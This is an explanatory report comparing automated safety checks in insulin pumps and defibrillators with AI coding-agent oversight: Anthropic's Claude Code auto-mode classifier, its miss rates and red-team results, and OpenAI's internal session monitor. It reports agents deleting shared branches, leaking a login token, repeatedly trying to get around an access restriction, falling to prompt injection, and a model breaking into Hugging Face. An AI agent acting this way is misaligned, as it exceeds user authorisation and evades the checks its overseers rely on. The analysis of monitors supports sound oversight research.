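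A needless stop does so little harm that a pump can also act on weaker evidence. Later models stop insulin when they predict that glucose will fall too low. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* includes a trial in which 81 children spent 42 nights with and without this feature. The feature cut the time that children aged 4 to 10 spent with low glucose from 6.2% to 3.1%, and the time for those aged 11 to 14 from 10.1% to 4.6%. Some of the predictions must have been wrong, but a wrong prediction meant missing only a little insulin.

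Pumps that suspend insulin automatically do not necessarily help families sleep better. *Fear of hypoglycemia and sleep in children with type 1 diabetes* reports a trial in which children and parents woke about as often with such a pump as with an ordinary pump and a separate sensor.

### Pumps that raise the dose

In automated insulin delivery systems, a program reads the sensor every few minutes and adjusts the flow of insulin up or down. Letting a pump increase the dose is riskier than letting it reduce the dose, because a falsely high reading can lead to an overdose. In the early home trials, which had 40 adult and adolescent participants, the program gave 17% more insulin overnight than the usual settings did, although the daily total was similar.

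Researchers usually judge these systems by time in range, the share of the day that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dl. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a 2026 review, cites a combined analysis of 65 randomised trials with 3,623 participants, in which automated delivery raised time in range by about 12 percentage points, or nearly three hours a day, without clearly reducing safety. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes a similar gain in a trial of 102 children under six, who can't be expected to manage an alarm. In type 2 diabetes, the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials with 786 people who have this form of the disease and found a gain of 22 points, or more than five hours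 a day.

In its 2026 standards, the American Diabetes Association calls automated delivery "the preferred insulin delivery system" for everyone with type 1 diabetes, according to Close Concerns' *ADA publishes 2026 Standards of Care*. It also dropped some of the treatment requirements patients had to meet before starting on such a system. Pumps that can both stop and add insulin by themselves are now doctors' default for type 1 diabetes, thirteen years after US regulators were considering whether a pump could stop it by itself.

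Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, notes that current automated insulin pumps still rely on users to announce meals and exercise. Pumped insulin acts more slowly than a meal raises glucose, so a system that waits for the sensor to show the rise responds too late. A newer Medtronic program may work without these announcements. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes encouraging early results from 24 adults, but a trial that small could easily miss a rare overdose.

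Automation has not got rid of the alarms either. In a survey by Everett and colleagues, 49% of people with automated systems had alarms several times a day, compared with 32% of those who had only a glucose monitor. A pump adds alarms, for example when something blocks the flow of insulin. People with automated systems were also more likely to ignore alarms often or always (36% compared with 20%). Only 18% of the people invited took the survey, and those who choose automated systems may differ from those who don't. Ignoring a low-glucose alarm is also more reasonable when the pump is already dealing with the problem.

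Responding to an alarm can be a mistake if the pump has already acted. *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes* describes people who eat when a predictive alarm sounds, although the pump has stopped their insulin. Their glucose then goes too high because the same low has been treated twice. In Everett's survey, 34% of people with automated systems said they often or always overcorrected lows. Pumps might prevent this by stopping insulin silently and sounding an alarm only if glucose keeps falling.

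### How a defibrillator recognises a dangerous rhythm

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator is a small device under the skin, usually with wires leading into the heart. It is mainly used to stop ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of pumping. The patient loses consciousness within seconds and dies within minutes without a shock. A warning could not help a patient who is alone, and a bystander would seldom have a defibrillator nearby.

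An implanted defibrillator first measures heart rate. According to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, treatment begins only if the rate exceeds a programmed limit for a programmed time. Many devices also compare features of the rhythm to rule out rhythms that start in the atria, the heart's upper chambers. For some fast rhythms, the device first tries antitachycardia pacing, a short burst of weak electrical pulses that can restore a normal rhythm without a shock.

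Heart rate is an imperfect guide, because a heart beating at 180 beats per minute may be in ventricular tachycardia or responding to a much less dangerous rhythm in the atria. A shock is inappropriate if the patient had no potentially life-threatening ventricular rhythm. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* reports that atrial rhythms caused more than 80% of the inappropriate shocks in an earlier defibrillator trial, MADIT II.

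Inappropriate defibrillator shocks are painful and frightening, and patients are awake when they happen. The shocks can also set off a dangerous rhythm, according to *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*. In the MADIT II trial, patients who received them had twice the risk of dying of those who did not. Some of that difference may reflect underlying illness, since atrial rhythm disorders, which can trigger these shocks, are more common in people with worse heart disease.

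Doctors originally set implanted defibrillators to act quickly. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* explains that doctors believed low rate limits and short detection times were necessary to prevent sudden death, and accepted that these settings would cause more inappropriate shocks.

### The MADIT-RIT trial

MADIT-RIT (Moss, Schuger and colleagues, 2012) tested that belief by randomly assigning 1,500 patients to three ways of programming the same kind of device. The patients were at risk of a life-threatening ventricular rhythm but had not yet had one. The table shows how long a fast rhythm had to last before the device began treatment.

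| Programming | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Over an average of 1.4 years, patients with high-rate programming were 79% less likely than those with conventional programming to have a first inappropriate treatment, and those with delayed programming were 76% less likely. Deaths from all causes were 55% lower with high-rate programming and 44% lower with delayed programming, though the 44% difference could be due to chance.

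The estimate for deaths is imprecise even in the high-rate group, where the data are compatible with a reduction of between 15% and 76%. The trial was also not designed mainly to measure deaths. The American College of Cardiology's summary, *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), calls the results "hypothesis generating". Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues later wrote in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* that the cause of the reduction was still incompletely understood.

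Shocks alone may not explain the result, since the ACC summary suggests that pacing may do harm too. The trial counted inappropriate pacing as well as inappropriate shocks, and pacing was very common with conventional programming at heart rates between 170 and 200 beats per minute. The summary also notes that appropriate treatments fell without an increase in bad outcomes. Many of the slower ventricular rhythms apparently stop on their own, so a device can correctly identify a ventricular rhythm and still treat it needlessly.

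Another trial, ADVANCE III, made a smaller change. The standard setting required 18 of the last 24 intervals between heartbeats to be short, and the longer setting required 30 of 40. At 200 beats a minute, 18 intervals take 5.4 seconds and 30 take 9. The longer setting reduced inappropriate shocks without causing more patients to faint.

In an editorial that Stuart quotes in *AHA*, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff drew from MADIT-RIT the general rule that doctors should favour "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy", even though the device would then systematically miss some important rhythms. The designers of Auto GCAS made a similar trade-off, partly to keep pilots from switching it off, but in MADIT-RIT the less active settings seem to have improved patients' survival.

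Practice changed after the trial. In a Japanese registry described in *Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients*, devices had typically treated ventricular tachycardia from 150 to 170 beats a minute. The new recommendation was to start at 170 and either wait 60 seconds or only record the rhythm. With modern programming, about 7% of patients receive an inappropriate shock within four years. But many people received their devices before the trial, and those devices can keep the old settings until a doctor changes them.

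Some doctors have gone further and programmed defibrillators to treat only rhythms above 220 beats a minute. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients with this setting. Each year 3.5% of them received appropriate treatment and 2% inappropriate treatment, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the programming. The registry had no comparison group, but the ratio of appropriate to inappropriate treatment is far better than the ratio of useful to useless alarms on the Philadelphia ward, where one alarm in a hundred was actionable.

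### When waiting is worthwhile

Waiting gives harmless and self-limiting episodes time to end, but it also delays treatment in a real emergency. Let n be the number of needless treatments that the wait prevents for each real emergency, C the harm from one needless treatment, and D the extra harm that the delay does in the emergency. Waiting is better if:

nC > D

Suppose nine out of ten episodes between 170 and 199 beats a minute would end within a minute without treatment. Waiting a minute then prevents nine needless treatments for each necessary one it delays, which is worthwhile unless the delay does more than nine times as much harm as a needless treatment. Many patients remain conscious at those rates, which keeps the harm from delay small. At 250 beats a minute, patients may already have collapsed, and even the delayed programming in MADIT-RIT waited only 2.5 seconds.

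The insulin pump is at the other extreme. A mistaken action does so little harm that there is little reason to wait, and a pump that acts on a prediction can do good despite being wrong more often. Uber's one-second delay before braking was not justified because the harm from waiting was enormous.

A wait or a higher rate limit can be less useful when a device has better evidence. Some defibrillators have a second wire that senses the atria, so they can compare the rhythms of the upper and lower chambers. *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks* estimated the effect of raising the rate limit from 170 to 200 beats per minute. Significantly fewer patients with single-wire devices would have had inappropriate shocks, but patients with two wires would have had no such benefit. The researchers did this analysis after the trial ended, so the result is only suggestive, but one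 would expect it if the second wire already excludes many of the atrial rhythms.

Patients can also provide evidence. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes asking them for confirmation through a phone app, since some tolerate a fast rhythm with few or no symptoms. An answer would show that the patient is conscious, which the device cannot determine from heart rate alone. The device would have to be allowed to shock if it received no answer, because a patient in cardiac arrest cannot reply.

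## A classifier that blocks an AI agent's commands: Claude Code

Unlike a defibrillator, an AI agent can safely wait for permission before it runs a command. Asking permission is less safe than this suggests, though, because users approve almost every request.

A coding agent is an AI model that does programming work on a user's computer. If a user asks it to fix a failing test, it reads files, edits code, runs commands and checks the results, repeating these steps until the work seems finished. It controls the computer through the shell, the text interface programmers use, so it can also delete files, publish private code or change a company's live systems. The AI company Anthropic originally made its coding agent, Claude Code, ask permission before every file write and shell command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

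Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of agents' mistakes from an internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code store. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls such agents overeager because they were trying to do the job but took a step the user had not intended. An agent can also misjudge how much a command will affect, or obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page (prompt injection).

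### What users did with the permission prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Many users had also changed their settings to see fewer prompts. By June, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and that another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

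An approval rate of 97% does not prove approval fatigue, though fatigue is the obvious explanation. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits before starting work, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than commands. But a user may reject a plan because it is a clumsy way to write the program, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well people spot danger.

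The rules and the disabled prompts are stronger evidence, because a user who never sees a command can't stop it. The time it takes to review prompts would by itself lead people to set such rules or disable the prompts. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Reading 200 prompts properly, at 30 seconds each, would take 100 minutes.

### How auto mode decides

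Auto mode, which Anthropic launched as a preview on 24 March 2026, replaces most of the prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that judges each action before it runs. A proposed action goes through these steps, and the first one that applies settles the matter:

1. Claude Code checks the rules that the user or the organisation has written. A rule can block an action, force a prompt or let the action through. Auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code it liked.
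2. It lets the agent read files, and edit most files in the project folder, where the user can usually review and undo the changes.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier commands, which could contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the classifier lacks some context. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier has no information showing whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up. A separate program scans the material the agent reads and warns the agent about text that looks like an attempt to hijack it.

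The classifier works in two stages. A quick check gives a yes or no without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. Only if it flags an action does a slower check reason through the same information. The slower check can therefore release actions but never block new ones, which reduces false alarms and adds misses. Anthropic published these figures in March:

| | Quick check alone | Both checks |
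|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real ones by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 by overeager agents in real sessions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, from 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The rules cover actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or services, or interfere with shared systems. The test is whether the user authorised the action, which is stricter than whether it would help with the task. For example, a user who types "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies on their own computer, so the classifier should stop the agent from deleting branches on the shared server. The user can lift many blocks by naming the exact action and its target.

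In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again.

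After a wrong block, the agent therefore usually needs just one more attempt. This means that C in the earlier inequality, the harm from a wrong intervention, is close to zero, as it was for a pump that stops insulin for a few minutes. The classifier can then be useful even if most of its blocks are mistakes. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. With the March error rates, 10,000 actions would lead to about 8 correct blocks and 40 wrong ones. A person who received those 48 alerts might learn to ignore them, but the agent can't run a blocked action just because the last few blocks were mistaken.

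If wrong blocks occurred independently at a rate of 0.4%, three in a row would happen by chance about once in 16 million tries. Three blocks in a row therefore nearly always have a common cause. The agent may keep trying to do something it should not do, or the classifier may lack information about the company's systems, which Anthropic's documentation gives as the usual reason.

Either way, the decision returns to someone who has probably not been watching. Going by the research on degrees of automation, that person is likely to have a poor grasp of the situation. Anthropic has made one small improvement. Since 30 October 2026, according to its release notes, Claude Code has let users approve an action from its list of recent blocks only if they can read the action in full.

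Auto mode gives the classifier the power to let commands run without a person's approval, which matters more than its power to block them. Under the old default, a command waited until a person allowed it. Now most commands run unless the classifier blocks them, so the most important comparison is between its misses and those of the people it replaced.

### A dangerous command in front of 1,053 testers

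Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

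The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which one can work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Apparently the commands that the classifier missed also looked acceptable to people. An organisation that keeps a human reviewer to catch the classifier's mistakes should therefore not assume that the two fail independently.

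Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. The testers' decline fits the usual account of approval fatigue, but fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the result, since they let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their ordinary work. Some may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared what happened to somebody else's computer.

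### Weaknesses of the study

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run for longer. It also designed the comparison and chose what to publish. The gap between 143 and 937 is too large to be sampling error, but the way the comparison was set up may have widened it.

The most serious doubt is whether the testers were motivated enough to read the commands carefully. A developer who might lose a week of work has more reason to read a command than someone whose pay does not depend on it. The students in the simulated chemical plant at least lost points for their mistakes. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. The 13.6% is good evidence that people can work through permission prompts almost without reading them, but a poor estimate of how often developers would stop the agent from deleting a database of their own.

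The decline over a session is less certain than the overall result. Anthropic does not report randomizing either the timing of the dangerous prompt or the number of prompts each tester saw. The testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the beginning. In that case, part of the fall from 17% to 5% would reflect differences between testers. The hospital study in which nurses slowed down over a shift has a similar limitation.

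The study also leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, as would a tester who rejected every prompt. The 0.4% false-positive rate comes from a different set of actions in March, and the classifier has changed since then. Anthropic did not publish a new rate in August, so outsiders can't tell whether better detection came with more false positives.

The March miss rate of 17%, which Anthropic called "the honest number", is based on only 52 actions. The classifier missed nine of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. But those actions came from agents doing real work, and they are probably harder to judge than commands a researcher wrote to be clearly dangerous.

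As further evidence that the classifier is useful, Anthropic cites the payroll software company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block. False alarms alone could account for that. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and judges about 26 of them per session, one session in ten would include a wrong block. To rule that out, Gusto would have to check whether the blocked actions were dangerous.

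### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026, where users, unlike testers, had something to lose. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

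These are shares of the flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and, from the same amount of use, 2,625 auto mode sessions, with 63 harmful sessions in each group. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented no harmful sessions. Anthropic doesn't report the number of flagged sessions or the total number of sessions.

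Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic had advised them to review high-stakes work themselves. If developers followed this advice, using manual approval for live databases and auto mode for everything else, severe harm would be more common in manual sessions even if the two modes were equally safe. Users who tried auto mode before its general release in July may also have been more skilled. The comparison makes it less likely that auto mode is much worse than manual approval in practice, but it cannot show that auto mode halves the harm.

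### Tests against deliberate attacks

Attackers test the classifier harder than overeager agents do, because they can search for what it misses. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research design attacks to get past the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened it, its miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of these attacks were new to Anthropic, so the improvement was not limited to cases it had studied.

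Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, which would be two successes if three models each faced 720 attempts. The agents resisted nearly all of these attacks on their own, so the test provides little evidence about what the classifier adds.

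Running one scenario ten times also gives less information than running ten different scenarios. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that usually worked, according to Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. One determined outsider's success does not show how often auto mode fails for ordinary users, but it shows that a perfect score on 72 scenarios did not guarantee that auto mode would stop every attack.

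### Should people approve each action?

Anthropic's case for making auto mode the default rests on comparing the classifier with typical users, not ideal reviewers. A developer who misses only 5 of every 100 dangerous commands when reviewing by hand would be less safe with a classifier that misses 11 or 17, but someone who performs like the paid testers would miss 86. On these figures, manual approval is safer only for people who catch more than about five in six dangerous commands.

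Auto mode also lets agents work for hours without stopping. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on business plans complete about 25% more code changes, but these users chose auto mode, so some of that difference may have existed already.

People whose settings already start sessions with permission checks off have the least protection, and the new default doesn't change their settings. Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch.

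Amazon also doubts that constant approval works. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, says that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and soon a poor one. He compares them with emergency room staff who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones.

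Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, the logs record who it acted for, and the person who deployed it is responsible for any damage. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, and each agent has a maximum set of permissions. Brandwine does not claim that any of this is foolproof. Holding people responsible may make them more careful about what they let an agent do, but it does not stop a bad command from running.

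Amazon still uses human review, however. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, it added senior engineer reviews of AI-assisted changes after an incident involving an AI agent's advice led to lost orders. The two policies are compatible because a senior engineer reviewing a finished change can see its purpose and makes only a few decisions a day, while a developer at a permission prompt sees a single command and may already have made a hundred decisions.

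The programmer and writer Simon Willison would rather limit what an agent can reach than judge what it is trying to do. When auto mode appeared, he wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that he was unconvinced by protections that rely on AI, because a model may not always give the same answer. He wanted agents to run by default in a sandbox, an environment with fixed limits on files and network connections. Those limits hold however persuasive or confused the agent is, and they don't require anyone to stay alert.

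The August results partly persuaded Willison (2026). In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he agrees that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that it let through 11% of dangerous commands, asks for more independent confirmation, and plans to put more effort into keeping harmful tools and private data out of agents' reach.

Sandboxes have drawbacks too. Anthropic notes that users must configure each new capability, and that tasks which need the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation. A sandbox also allows unwanted deletions as well as wanted ones among the files it lets the agent change. An agent that has to update a live database needs access to it, so someone or something has to judge the command. Users can run a sandbox and the classifier together, which seems better for most work than relying on either alone.

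### Redesigning the reviewer's job

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept that people oversee agents badly but blame the way companies have designed the work. Users must pursue a goal, follow a fast stream of technical detail and judge the safety of each step at the same time. As agents do more, users also lose practice in the skills they need to notice mistakes; in the paper's words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight, but Mitchell and colleagues find that such rules barely address whether a person could provide it at every decision.

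Research on automation suggests several remedies. An agent could finish a logical unit of work, present all the changes together, and stop for explicit approval only before consequential steps. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, and make sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving. The last condition is hard to meet with a coding agent, because the user who approves its commands is usually the person who wants the job finished.

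Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether reviewers catch them. This would measure r, the catch rate, for an organisation's own reviewers and work. Anthropic did this once in its study, with strangers. Planted errors might also keep reviewers attentive by making problems less rare. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

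One objection they consider is that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions partway through a plan. They also say the problem could get worse. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, agents may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage checking.

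This position paper does not test its remedies on people who supervise coding agents. Anthropic's study does not refute it, because the testers had the kind of prompt that Mitchell and colleagues criticise. No one has yet compared the classifier with people who review fewer, larger and better-explained decisions. Until someone does, the evidence supports replacing human approval of every command, but not the broader view that people cannot oversee agents.

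The classifier also needs oversight. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) observes that leading AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which may make that oversight hard for people to verify. Claude Code's agent and classifier are normally both Claude models, so they may miss some of the same problems, much as one maintenance error could affect both of an airliner's sensors.

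### Why large companies got the default later

Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's individual and small-team plans on 14 August 2026. Enterprise customers, and those who use Claude through its programming interface or a cloud provider, still had to turn it on. Anthropic said that this gave administrators time to review the change. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that when auto mode launched in March, a team could not use it until its administrator approved it.

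It is understandable for an administrator who decides for a whole company to be cautious. Suppose the company has 500 developers, each with an agent that takes 200 actions a day that need a check, and one action in 10,000 is dangerous. If the developers perform like the paid testers, about nine of the 10 dangerous actions each day get through, each approved by a named developer. The classifier lets through about one. That makes the company much safer, but it may not make the administrator safer, because nobody approved that one action and the administrator who switched auto mode on is the person most exposed to blame.

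Since version 2.1.283, which Anthropic released by early October, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode by default, on every plan and with every provider. According to Anthropic's documentation, organisations that use the configuration for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information, still start in manual mode. Runs with no person present also start in manual mode, and Claude Code denies any action in them that would need approval unless the user has arranged approval in advance. Administrators can also set another default or forbid auto mode.

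In late October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps for individual and team subscribers. Enterprise administrators will get an email before auto mode becomes the default for their organisations.

### Reviewing high-stakes changes by hand

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on. A miss rate of 11% or 17% matters far more when a mistake could lose a customer database than when it could waste an hour at most. Such changes are also a small part of most developers' work, so checking each one carefully takes little time.

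Some of Anthropic's customers already divide their work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's own site, describes a cloud engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode when a session touches production systems and verifies each step by hand. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro does the same before Claude Code posts comments on colleagues' work. At Garner Health, a manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A sent message is hard to take back, and a mistake in one embarrasses the person whose name is on it.

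The advice works only if people review commands much better than the testers did. Even at the start of a session, the testers caught just 17% of dangerous commands, so being rested does not guarantee careful review. The reviewer may also be the only check. In the order that Anthropic documents, a rule that forces a prompt for a certain command normally applies before the command reaches the classifier, so the person decides instead of the classifier. A company that adds such a rule for database deletions makes them safer only if its engineers catch more bad deletions than the classifier would. They are more likely to catch them if the prompt names the database, shows how many records would be deleted and confirms that a backup exists.

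## Reviewing AI agents with a limited number of human checks: OpenAI's internal monitor

Anthropic's classifier judges a command before it runs, whereas OpenAI's monitor for the coding agents its own staff use reviews each session after it ends. An AI model reads every session, and people investigate the suspicious ones. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes the system as OpenAI disclosed it in March 2026. Agents inside an AI company need particular care because they can reach some of the company's systems and read the code behind its safeguards.

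The monitor ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model. It received the whole session, including the results of the agent's commands and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. This gave it much more context than Claude Code's classifier has. It looked for behaviour that conflicted with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it classified any suspicious behaviour by type and severity and alerted the staff who investigate. People saw only the flagged sessions, which also protected the privacy of their colleagues' work.

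### About 1,000 alerts in five months

The monitor read tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because OpenAI's staff were deliberately provoking bad behaviour to test the system (red-teaming). No real session triggered the highest-severity alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an agent that schemes coherently.

If the total was 30 million sessions, one in 30,000 produced a moderate alert, and the staff received about seven a day. Even at an hour per alert, one person could investigate each day's alerts in a working day. Alarm fatigue is unlikely with so few alerts, but the low number does not show that agents rarely misbehave, because a monitor with a very strict threshold would also raise few alerts.

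OpenAI said that the monitor did not cover less than 0.1% of the traffic, mainly in unusual or local set-ups. For 30 million sessions, 0.1% would be 30,000. The percentage also applied only to internal coding agents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face during testing in July. The alert that OpenAI's staff received on 27 June therefore presumably came from a different tool. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. If a company monitors only the models it considers dangerous, it will not be monitoring a dangerous model that it has underestimated.

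### What a later warning can prevent

If an agent deleted a database ten minutes into a four-hour session, the alert under the March system could arrive as late as four hours and 20 minutes after the deletion, and somebody would then have to read it. The monitor could not have prevented the deletion, but its alert might prompt staff to restore a backup before anyone relied on the missing data.

A late warning is more useful when harm builds slowly. At Target, the thieves' software was in place for two days before any card data left the network, so an alert half an hour after each step would have been early enough if anyone had acted on it. Staff can also cancel a login that an agent has exposed, or remove the cause of the problem. In one case, an agent repeatedly tried to get around an access restriction before complying. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this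 and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

Agents leave people less time to step in than most machines in the earlier cases did. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds takes 180 in half an hour. An international scientific assessment found that agents' failures are distinctive partly because people have fewer opportunities to intervene (cited in Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government).

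In March, OpenAI said that faster review would make the monitor more valuable for security and could eventually let it check actions before they ran. Blocking actions would also make false alarms more disruptive. If the monitor wrongly stopped 0.1% of 30 million sessions over five months, it would interrupt 30,000 of them, or about 200 a day.

### Why the number of misses is unknown

To count the monitor's misses, OpenAI would have to find the harmful sessions that raised no alert. It acknowledged in March that it could not yet confidently measure the miss rate in real traffic.

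The most direct method is to read a random sample of unflagged sessions, but this works badly when harm is rare. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged sessions and found nothing wrong, as many as one in 1,000 could still plausibly be harmful, which would mean 30,000 among 30 million. Reading those 3,000 sessions would take 250 hours at five minutes each, and long agent sessions take much longer than that.

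Employees' reports offer another check. The monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, and it found further incidents that people might have overlooked. This is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on the number of reports. If there were 20, a monitor that misses 14% of incidents would still have about a 5% chance of catching them all. Employees also report only what they notice, and conspicuous misbehaviour is probably easier for the monitor to detect too.

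OpenAI can also test the monitor on cases where it already knows the answer. The March version scored perfectly on a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, although OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real use in several ways. By late October, OpenAI was also using recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic. These tests can reveal weaknesses, but a miss rate on simulated attacks applies to real misbehaviour only if the attacks resemble it.

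*Technical primer* (2026), published in December by the UK government's AI Security Institute, still describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. It also warns that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops. For example, a monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought depends on future models continuing to reason in text that people and other models can follow.

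### How the monitor's powers have changed

OpenAI now has several automated systems that can stop an agent, but they act in different situations.

| 2026 | What the system watches | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| March | Internal coding sessions, after they end | Alert staff within 30 minutes of the end |
| April | Coding agents' requests to leave their sandbox | Approve or deny an action before it runs |
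| August | Training of capable models, and tool use by the Astra model | Alert staff, with a target of 30 minutes after the suspicious activity |
| November | All activity by frontier research models | Alert security staff and pause the work if a model reaches the internet |

The April system is Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Codex works in a sandbox and must ask permission to do anything outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a separate AI agent can now answer those requests instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, this reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised. If it denies a request, Codex must find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user, as OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*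 explains.

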